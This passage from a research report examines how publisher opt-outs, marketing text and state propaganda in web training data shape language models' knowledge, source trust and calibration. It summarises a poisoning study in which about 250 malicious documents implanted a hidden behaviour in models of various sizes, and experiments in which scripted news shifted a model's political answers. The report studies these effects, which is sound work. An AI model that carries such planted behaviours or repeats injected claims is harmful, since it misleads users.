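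To test the effect of the blocked medical pages, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without any opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion. They trained one version with the medical pages, in their natural proportion, and one without. The version with them scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a set of questions drawn from biomedical research papers, compared with 61.4% for the version without. On Pinocchio's questions about public health and science, it scored 46.9% instead of 44.5%. Restoring news sites instead gave a PubMedQA score of 61.2%, and restoring mathematics and science sites gave 61.6%, so the gain seems to come from the medical text itself.

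The blocked medical text amounts to ten billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 4.5 trillion in the reduced corpus. At that proportion, the last stage can have contained only around 200 million tokens of it. The improvement would be impressive for so little text, and each score comes from a single run, so the experiment is worth repeating. In a shorter version, with 100 billion tokens of training in total, adding the medical pages did not improve the PubMedQA score (57.4% without them and 57.0% with them).

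*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, found a similar contrast between general and specialised knowledge. The study removed one genre at a time from a model's additional training data and repeated the others more often to keep the total amount constant. Grammar scores changed by less than one percentage point, but knowledge of regional expressions depended heavily on which genres remained, probably because many of those expressions appear mainly in old Québec literature.

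Models can learn grammar from almost any text, but they can learn a rare expression or the results of a particular drug trial from only a few sources. If publishers keep withdrawing their writing, models' general scores could stay flat for years while they get worse at subjects that few others write about.

### Training on advertising alone

Myntti and colleagues, whose token counts by register appear above, also trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each register, using 100 billion tokens per model. The table shows the average accuracy of some of these models on nine standard tests.

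| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on advertisements and commercial pages was the third worst of all those tested. It scored below random guessing on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

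The rest of the table doesn't support the conclusion that persuasive text is bad for models and factual text is good. Much of the Opinion register, such as its sermons, is also meant to persuade, yet the model trained on it was one of the better ones. Adding Opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study. The model trained on News, which editors usually check, was one of the worse ones.

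The difference may come from how much a text explains. A typical product page gives a name, a price and some short claims, while a reviewer or a preacher gives reasons and describes how people behave. The Opinion model did particularly well on tests of common sense and social situations. Myntti and colleagues also used a version of the corpus with little cleaning, so their commercial text probably included many fragments that most developers would discard.

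If thin writing is the problem, test scores would not reveal a problem with better-written marketing. The magnesium shop's long article on sleep habits explains things and gives reasons, so it might well improve a model's test scores while teaching the model that the tablets work.

Training only on advertising is also far from anything that opt-outs could cause. The invented corpus earlier in this report went from 15% persuasive text to 16.7%. In Myntti and colleagues' experiment, replacing the natural mixture with only commercial text lowered scores by 6.4 percentage points. If the harm grew in a straight line, the change in the invented corpus would lower scores by about 0.1 points. The true relationship is unlikely to be a straight line, but an effect of that size would be too small to notice on these tests. None of the other mixtures they tried contained commercial text, so the experiment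 did not measure the effect of a small amount.

### Do newspapers help?

Norwegian researchers got a much better result from newspapers. Norway's Ministry of Culture wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors whose work is used to train AI, so de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The basic corpus had 40 billion words of web text, computer code, public documents and older books. The extended one had 82 billion, of which about 27 billion came from copyrighted books and newspapers. The other added text was mostly from the web and code, partly to keep the balance between languages, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the copyrighted material.

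The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.7% higher across nine skills. When the researchers instead started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the copyrighted text added only 0.6%. They suggest that Mistral may already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind helped little, or that its training data may have included similar copyrighted text.

To measure the effect of each source, de la Rosa and colleagues gave the basic model extra training on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its total score by 6.4% and nonfiction books by 3.2%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. They did not give the basic model the same amount of extra training on its old corpus, so some of the gains may come from more training.

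The newspaper gain also comes from only two of the nine skills. The score for Norwegian language, which covers grammar, punctuation and idioms, rose from 38.3 to 58.2, and translation rose from 41.6 to 52.9. Over the other seven skills together, the newspaper model scored slightly lower than the basic one, with 329 points against 334. World knowledge rose only from 41.1 to 41.6, so on these tests, training on newspapers improved the model's Norwegian but added few facts. English has far more edited text left on the open web, so an English model would probably lose less of these language skills if newspapers withdrew.

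After seeing the project's results, some rights-holders objected to how the researchers had interpreted an older agreement covering some of the newspapers in the basic corpus. The team removed about 1 billion words and trained new models, which performed about as well as the originals. But the team had removed only about 1 billion of 40 billion words, and the tests would not have covered most of what those newspapers had reported.

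The Swedish study *Reading the News* (2026) helps explain why news did badly in one experiment and well in another. It tested 3-billion-parameter models that were given further training on journalism, alone and in various mixtures. On newsroom tasks, such as writing an article's opening paragraph, journalism alone gave the worst result, below the model's score before the extra training. Journalism mixed with computer code, English and general Swedish text gave the best. The likely reason is that a model trained further on only one kind of text loses other abilities it needs. Myntti and colleagues' news model never learned those abilities, while the Norwegian model had first been trained on 40 billion words of other text.

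The evidence on books is thinner. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text less well when their additional training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books that its hosts took offline after infringement complaints. The paper suggests that this happened because experts wrote the books. But one of the test collections consisted of books, and training on books should help a model predict them, whoever the authors are.

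### Viral posts and sensational posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong et al., 2025) is a pilot study that continued training four finished chat models on posts from Twitter, now X. It defines junk posts in two ways, only one of which has much to do with persuasion.

The first definition of junk was based only on a post's length and engagement. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these. For the second definition, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each post as junk or high quality. Junk included conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait, shallow lifestyle boasting and promotional content. Human raters agreed with 76% of the model's labels.

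Each model trained on 1.22 million tokens of posts three times, then had a short round of instruction training. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, the model that changed most. In the first test, the model reasons step by step through science questions, and in the second, it finds information in long documents. The last column shows results from a multiple-choice personality test. All scores run from 0 to 100.

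| Additional training text | Science reasoning | Long documents | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 2.2 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 39.7 |
| Posts labelled junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 46.1 |
| 80% labelled junk, 20% high quality | 77.6 | 92.9 | 9.3 |
| Posts labelled high quality | 76.6 | 93.8 | 25.8 |

Short, popular posts damaged the model most. It often answered without reasoning first, which accounted for about three-quarters of its mistakes on the science questions. Length was only part of the cause, since science reasoning fell further when Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone than when they selected by length alone.

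Posts labelled junk, the closer match to persuasive content, did less harm, and the harm disappeared when a fifth of the text was high quality. That row of the table is the most relevant here because opt-outs will never leave a corpus with only clickbait. The junk label also covered other content, such as conspiracy theories, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of promotional posts.

Junk text caused only part of the damage. When the researchers used ordinary web pages from C4 instead of posts, the science score still fell to 66.6, about half the drop that the popular posts caused. Any crude extra training seems to disturb a finished chat model. But C4 did little harm on long documents (90.3), so the popular posts had an effect of their own there.

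The personality results are much less reliable, because the scores move too erratically to show much about what a model learned from its training text. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody had liked, yet the version trained on 80% junk-labelled posts scored lower than the one trained on none. The score of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, rose only from 0.3 to 1.1 when popular posts replaced ignored ones. Posts labelled junk also made Llama more agreeable and slightly less narcissistic.

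### How far the results reach

Across the experiments, models performed better when their training data was varied. Models trained only on adverts, only on news or only on viral posts did badly, but removing 8% of a large, varied corpus barely affected general ability, and a modest share of good posts offset a large share of bad ones. Losing expert publishers reduced specialised knowledge, most clearly in medicine. Opt-outs at the level seen in early 2025 therefore do not appear to make models generally less capable.

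A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because these tests mostly consist of questions with one correct answer. None of them measures the kind of judgement that went into the doctors' magnesium review. The closest is the Norwegian score for fairness and truthfulness, which is based partly on questions about common misconceptions. Extra training on nonfiction books raised this score from 53.5 to 56.5, while extra training on newspapers lowered it to 48.0. But the score also measures social bias, so it is unclear whether either model became better or worse at rejecting falsehoods.

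Model size could make these effects stronger or weaker. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models pick up rare facts more readily, so they may lose more when the only good source disappears. But they may also be better at piecing together the same facts from scattered copies. Xing and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose score on the science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on the popular posts. They didn't train it on comparison text, so the extra training itself could account for some of that drop. Larger replications of any of these experiments are hard to find.

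Later training may also hide or repair some of the differences. In the Norwegian study, training on about 5,000 instructions narrowed the gap between the basic and extended models from 28 points to 13. Llama's science reasoning score remained 17 points below the original even after ten times the usual amount of instruction training. Neither study used anything like the post-training that large AI companies give their chatbots.

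The missing experiment would replace expert pages in the training data with sellers' pages on the same topics, a few percent at a time, and then measure the models' stated confidence that magnesium works. A university with access to a supercomputer could easily run it using Myntti and colleagues' setup, in which each model took about 84 hours to train on 64 dual-chip processors.

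## How does a model choose between a common claim and a reliable one?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide to its result is research on how models handle training pages that disagree. One account is that a claim influences a model more when it appears more often, whoever makes it. The other is that a model learns which kinds of sources tend to be right and learns less from the rest.

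The earlier magnesium example, in which 20% of expert pages and 95% of sellers' pages say that the tablets work, shows how much depends on which account is correct. Let $E$ and $S$ be the amounts of expert and seller text, and let $w$ be the weight of a seller's page relative to an expert's. The model's probability for "it works" is then

$$p = \frac{0.20E + 0.95wS}{E + wS}.$$

The table starts from equal amounts of both kinds of text and then removes half of the expert pages.

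| Weight of a seller's page ($w$) | All expert pages present | Half the expert pages gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 57.5% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 45% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

Giving sellers' pages less weight lowers the probability that the model repeats their claim, but losing experts still raises it unless the model ignores sellers entirely. The probability rises most if the weight on sellers' pages rises too. If a model starts with a weight of 0.25 and ends up treating sellers' and experts' pages alike, with half the experts gone, the probability goes from 35% to 70%. The outcome therefore depends on how large the weight is and whether sellers can raise it.

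### The case for volume

Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its corpus, so the model is more likely to state a claim that appears on more pages, whether or not the claim is true. Identical wording strengthens this effect, because each copy trains the model to produce the same sequence of tokens.

State propaganda is plentiful and repetitive, and researchers can trace it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies, five of them about China. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call this material state-coordinated media. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences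 with these articles.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. The researchers report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copied text from anywhere with the pages of a single website. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, a fairer comparison, the ratio was still large at 12 to 1.

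Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blacklist like the one used for TildeOpen would miss most of them. For the same reason, learning to discount the official outlets wouldn't help a model much.

Waight and colleagues also tested commercial models for traces of the same text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

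The causal evidence comes from experiments on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers trained copies of it on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of a single kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web text. They then gave every copy the same English instruction training. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared a copy's answer with that of a version that had only the instruction training, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was picked almost 80% of the time. Other state news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

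The original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

This experiment shows that the text changed the model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining. The scripted articles came last, when text probably has more influence, and they made up all of the extra training. In a real corpus they would be mixed with many other kinds of text. The comparison with other state news also doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the scripted articles may be more flattering.

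The next two studies asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question was in. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, a larger model. Questions from real users gave similar results.

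These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't establish that state media are the reason. Even Chinese text with no government involvement may be more favourable to China than English text is.

The last study covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in that language favoured its government, compared with answers in English. This is a correlation, and propaganda is only one possible cause. Another possible cause is that a free press publishes a lot of criticism. In the freest countries, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. Either explanation would fit the argument that volume matters, because in both a model's answers follow the balance of what people have published in a language.

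The audits used models that are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated three of the studies with newer models and posted the results on the paper's companion site. The main results hold. Every newer model still gives more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers, now across 38 countries, is −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models also complete far more phrases from memory, both state-coordinated and ordinary.

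Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence on models to be strongest when it publishes a great deal, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and belongs mostly to one country. Supplement sellers meet the first condition and partly meet the second, because many retailers copy the manufacturer's description, but those writing in English do not meet the third at all. Their influence on an English answer about magnesium should therefore be weaker than the Chinese results suggest, though a seller writing in a small language could have an influence much closer to those results. A smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggested that public health authorities can influence models in the same way, so experts can also benefit from publishing a great deal.

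One-sided text that a chatbot retrieves can also affect its answer, even if the chatbot was never trained on that text. Li and colleagues, who compiled the WorldStateMedia dataset, gave four models articles to read and then asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. Wikipedia articles made the English answers more accurate in seven of eight settings. State media articles made them less accurate in eight of sixteen settings and more accurate in only two. Answers differed most between languages when the models read only the English-language state media of the country whose language the question was in.

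The test favours Wikipedia, because it counts an answer as accurate if it agrees with Wikipedia. The models tested were also old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Still, if they had reliably discounted interested parties, state media should have done less harm. Pooling the articles of all the rival governments made the answers more consistent across languages, but also the least accurate.

### Learning which sources to rely on

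Giving more weight to reliable pages is an easy way for a model to predict text better. Other writers repeat and build on what a careful source reports, so learning its contents helps the model predict many other pages. Learning from an unreliable source helps much less.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models pick up on this difference. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model in two stages:

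1. The model saw statements that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings, or tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other tag never did.
2. The model saw statements about new aliases, again with both tags but without any questions and answers.

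The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the statement had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage had rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The effect was small but clear. It was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

In another version, the tag was right only 95% of the time, and the model learned more from false statements with the good tag than from true statements with the bad one. Content marketing may have a similar effect. The magnesium shop's article on sleep habits is right about caffeine and bedtimes. If such articles are right on most points, a model trained on them may also absorb their claims about the tablets, even if those are false.

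The data were artificial, and one result remains unexplained. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag.

Web pages carry no such tags, but writing style might serve the same purpose. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose that truthful sources write in similar ways, so a model can group them into a truthful "persona" and use it on subjects where it has no other evidence. To test this, they trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions and asked it about unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it.

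A model learns nothing about the climate from being taught that blood type doesn't determine personality, so the training must have changed something more general. That could be a persona, or a simpler habit of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a second set of misconceptions from another source, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

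Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic from invented sources, some of which used the wrong meaning for an operation. When a group of sources was right about nearly everything, the model could treat a source in that group as reliable on an operation it had not seen that source use. When each source was right about a different set of operations, the model had no consistent basis for doing so. If real corpora work like this, a model benefits when expert writing has recognisable features in common, such as the abstracts, confidence intervals and cautious conclusions of medical journals. A doctor's chatty blog lacks these features, so a model may treat it as less reliable than it is.

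### What source labels do

Developers could make sources easier to recognise by putting a label at the start of each page. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried this with invented biographies. Useful biographies made up one-eighth of the training text, and the model saw each one 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of so many people that the model saw most of them no more than once.

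The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model could store by up to a factor of 20, even though the useful biographies appeared in training as often as before. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two, without any explanation of what the token meant. When each labelled biography appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose for real pages.

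When the junk instead repeated a small number of facts, it did no harm. Slogans that thousands of shops repeat may therefore take up little room in a model, while large numbers of unique product details may take up more. But the junk never contradicted the useful biographies, so the experiment shows only that a model can prioritise a labelled source, and doesn't test whether it would favour that source when other sources contradict it.

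Several studies have since tried labels on real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each page's address during training did as well on nine tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) also reports faster learning and offers two explanations. The model may learn which sources are useful and give them priority, or the labels may help it organise what it reads without teaching it which sources are better.

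The evidence leans towards the second explanation. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, scoring each page's educational quality did not speed up training. If addresses helped mainly by identifying good pages, these scores should have helped too. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that both the domain name and the rest of the address helped, and the rest of an address usually describes the page's topic. However, the studies disagree about topic labels. *Metadata Conditioning* found that topic labels written by a model worked about as well as domain names, while *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that its broader topic and format labels made no noticeable difference.

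Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring context that isn't stated. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages with and without labels. The models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, which gave few clues about the kind of text, but caught up on longer ones. A chatbot question such as "does magnesium help with sleep?" is also very short, and it doesn't indicate whether the answer should come from a journal or a shop.

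### Reliable, or only consistent?

A model cannot independently check whether magnesium helps people sleep. During pretraining it can only compare pages with other pages, so a model that seems to favour reliable sources may instead be favouring sources that agree with the majority.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each, such as different birthplaces and employers. They wrote each set in a different style, with the same number of texts for both. They then trained Llama 2 7B on all the texts and checked which version it gave more probability. A model that ignored style would favour each version 50% of the time.

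| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

So style does affect what a model learns, and how often a claim appears can't be the only factor. The preference is modest, but it grew with model size in the series of models compared, which suggests that today's much larger models may have a stronger one.

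Li, Cao and colleagues then looked for its cause by attributing conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers and adding unattributed texts that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favour the group that most of these texts supported, even on facts that no other text mentioned. The same method changed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, which disappeared when the supporting texts were evenly split and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels.

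On this evidence, it is hard to separate how common a claim is from how reliable it is. A model gives less weight to a source that disagrees with most of the rest of its training data. This works well when most pages are right, but it could favour sellers when most pages come from them.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether models prefer the truth itself. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the mistakes were random, and in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to that solution and every mistake the error generator could have made. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution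 50%.

When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, it did so in 48.8%, or 49.3% after correcting for solution length, so it showed no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, with 54% to 57% for random mistakes and about 50% for consistent ones. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the model usually followed it. It favoured the false version in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

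An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour the truth because it is simpler to describe than a collection of errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim after finding that the usual scoring method exaggerates the preference. The method compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, so when mistakes can take many forms, each one scores low on its own. In one exception to the general pattern, models favoured the correct answer (55.6%) over a consistent false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem.

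Random mistakes resemble the errors of careless amateurs, who are wrong in different ways, while a consistent false rule resembles an industry's message, such as sellers all claiming that magnesium helps people sleep. Small models doing sums are very different from chatbots discussing supplements, but if the result carries over, models would filter out scattered errors better than they filter out a shared sales pitch.

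### Shares and counts

A claim's influence sometimes depends more on the number of pages that make it than on their share of all pages, the measure used so far. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) describes experiments in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in a model. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

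The larger corpus did not protect the model from the documents, so their effect did not depend only on their share of the training data. For some kinds of learning, a small group can therefore have an effect however big the web gets, and a persuader who contributes very little of a corpus may still have a substantial influence.

Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that it covered simple, low-stakes behaviours. It also differed from an ordinary dispute between sources, because nothing else in the corpus contradicted the hidden behaviour, whereas many pages contradict the magnesium shop. The number of pages making a claim probably matters most when nobody else discusses the subject, such as what a new brand of tablet contains, and their share of the total matters more when many pages disagree.

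If a model needs to see a fact some fixed number of times to learn it, losing expert pages hardly matters while enough copies remain. Suppose the model needs 100 copies and 55% of expert pages are withdrawn. A finding that appeared on 1,000 pages would still have 450 copies, but one that appeared on 150 would have about 68, too few for the model to learn it. This would help explain why Fan and colleagues found little loss of general knowledge when they removed opted-out sites, but some loss in medicine.

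### Marketing in the style of experts

The two accounts predict different results when a shop rewrites its sales page to read like a review article. If only the volume of text matters, the rewrite has no effect, because the claim still appears the same number of times. If models give less weight to text written in a seller's style, the rewrite gives the claim more influence, closer to that of a claim in a real review.

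The results on style favour the second prediction, at least for invented facts in a 7-billion-parameter model. If that prediction is right, plain advertising should have less influence than its 15% to 19% share of web text suggests, and imitation expert writing should have more influence than its share suggests. Quality filters add to this effect because the marketing that passes them tends to read like an article, which is the kind a model is least likely to discount.

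A sales page rewritten to resemble expert writing may still name one brand, link to a checkout and cite only favourable trials. A large model could learn that pages with these features often disagree with other pages, but none of the experiments tested whether a model can spot a good imitation. It is also unclear whether the stronger source preferences found in larger models would help, because a larger model might recognise subtler signs of marketing or give even more credit to a formal style.

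How well it works for sellers to imitate the style of medical journals should also depend on the subject. A model presumably gives weight to that style because journals agree with other sources on thousands of topics, so sellers who copy it wouldn't quickly lose the benefit if some journals closed to crawlers. The imitation should work better for a new supplement that no doctor has studied than for magnesium. Almost all the pages about the new supplement would come from sellers and make similar claims, while real reviews of magnesium still contradict the shop, even if fewer of them are open to crawlers.

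If enough sellers make their pages look like reviews, pages in that style would contradict other sources more often. A model that learns from agreement would then give less weight to all of them, including the real reviews. The doctors' article on magnesium would lose influence even if its journal had never blocked crawlers.

An experiment could separate the two accounts fairly cheaply. Researchers could invent a supplement, write the same false claim about it in the style of a shop and in the style of a journal, and train models on different numbers of each alongside a fixed set of honest reviews. If only volume matters, the same number of pages in either style would shift the model's answers equally. If the model discounts claims written in a shop's style, it would take fewer journal-style pages to produce the same shift, and the difference would show how much protection against false claims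 is lost when marketers imitate journals.

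## Does persuasive text make models overconfident?

Suppose a chatbot tells its users that magnesium tablets improve sleep and adds that it is 90% sure. One such answer can't show whether the chatbot is overconfident. A hundred answers at that level of confidence can, because about ninety of them should be right. A model is calibrated if the match holds at every level:

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

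Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often one for every ten percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers, with average accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$.

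For example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90% and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60% and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. The model is underconfident about the 40 answers, but ECE treats gaps in both directions the same. Its average confidence is 78% and its overall accuracy is 71%, so on average it is overconfident by 7 points.

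A low ECE doesn't require much knowledge. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model improves this score by giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

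Confidence can mean the probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer, how often it repeats the answer when asked again, a percentage it states, or wording such as "might" or "certainly". Persuasive text could affect the probabilities and the wording differently.

### Calibrated to the corpus

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards calibration. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a set of yes-or-no answers, but only 60% of them match the text. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average loss on them from 0.696 to 0.673, and training favours such changes. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

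Their experiments support the assumption. They asked each model every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

During pretraining, though, the "right" answer is whatever text comes next on the page. Web pages are mostly accurate on trivia, so a model calibrated to its corpus is also roughly calibrated to the world. Supplements are a harder case. Suppose 100 pages discuss one supplement, and sellers and experts withdraw their pages at the same rates that shopping sites and highly rated news outlets, respectively, ban GPTBot.

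| What the pages say | Pages before | Withdrawn | Pages after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers: it works | 60 | 4% | 57.6 | 71.0% |
| Experts: it does not work | 30 | 55% | 13.5 | 16.6% |
| Unsure | 10 | 0% | 10 | 12.3% |

The share of pages that contain the claim "it works" rises from 60% to 71%, although nobody has run a new trial. A model that matches its corpus is calibrated when predicting what a page will contain, both before and after this rise.

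The model's error about whether supplements work is only visible across many of them. Suppose 100 supplements each have this mix of pages, and 30 of them work. The model's confidence that a supplement works is 30 percentage points too high before the withdrawal and 41 points too high afterwards. Nothing in pretraining penalises the extra 11 points.

Real models depart from this arithmetic. They can give less weight to sources that tend to disagree with the rest, and they may not reproduce the shares exactly. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave four small models two versions of the biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each pair differed in one fact, such as the person's university. The models became uncertain between the two versions, while copies that had seen only one version became nearly sure of it. This result fits the arithmetic, but Krestnikov found that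 models favoured correct solutions over equally common wrong ones when the errors were random.

The example also assumes that every page that expresses uncertainty stays open. If experts wrote those pages too, and withdrew them at the same 55% rate, the share of pages saying "it works" would reach 76%.

The wording of a question also matters. The same model could be well calibrated when a user asks what randomised trials have found, which is the language of expert pages, but badly overconfident when a user asks for the best sleep supplement, which is the language of shops.

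### Facts that appear only once

The loss of expert pages can also cause errors even when no seller has written anything. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated model must sometimes invent arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it cannot work out from anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to questions and answers. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

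Withdrawal would turn some well-documented facts into facts of this kind. Suppose three expert pages report the dose used in a trial, and each has a 55% chance of closing. The chance that exactly one stays open is 41%, and the chance that none does is 17%.

A base model that invents a dose is not necessarily overconfident, because it may assign a low probability to each of many possible doses. A user who sees only one fluent answer could not know this.

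### Learning to sound certain

The tone of sales writing could also make models overconfident. Linguists call words such as "might" and "perhaps" hedges, and words such as "undoubtedly" boosters. The linguist Ken Hyland found that hedges were considerably more common than boosters in research articles. If those articles disappear from the training data and sales pages remain, models will train on fewer carefully hedged claims.

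Comparable counts for sales pages are hard to find, and the contrast may be weaker than it seems. Supplement sellers have legal reasons to hedge. On American labels, they often say only that a product "may support" sleep, next to a notice that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim. A press release about the same product may have no hedges.

Hedges and boosters don't always show how sure a writer is. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted such phrases in a popular training corpus's posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The table shows how often the phrases appeared per million words.

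| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The people offering answers hedged more than the people asking for help. Some of the hedging was politeness, and "I'm sure" often came from someone admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error".

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models learn these habits. They tested 50 phrases by placing each one just before the space where a model had to answer a trivia question. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got 47% right after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. Much of the drop came from verbs such as "realize", which imply that the statement after them is true. GPT-4 also did better after expressions of doubt, but the gap was smaller, at 82% to 79%.

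This experiment changed the wording of prompts, not the training data, so it can't show that confident training text makes a model overconfident. The result even suggests that training on a lot of boastful text could help, if a model learns from it that such wording often comes before a wrong answer. But a model could recognise an unreliable tone and still write in it.

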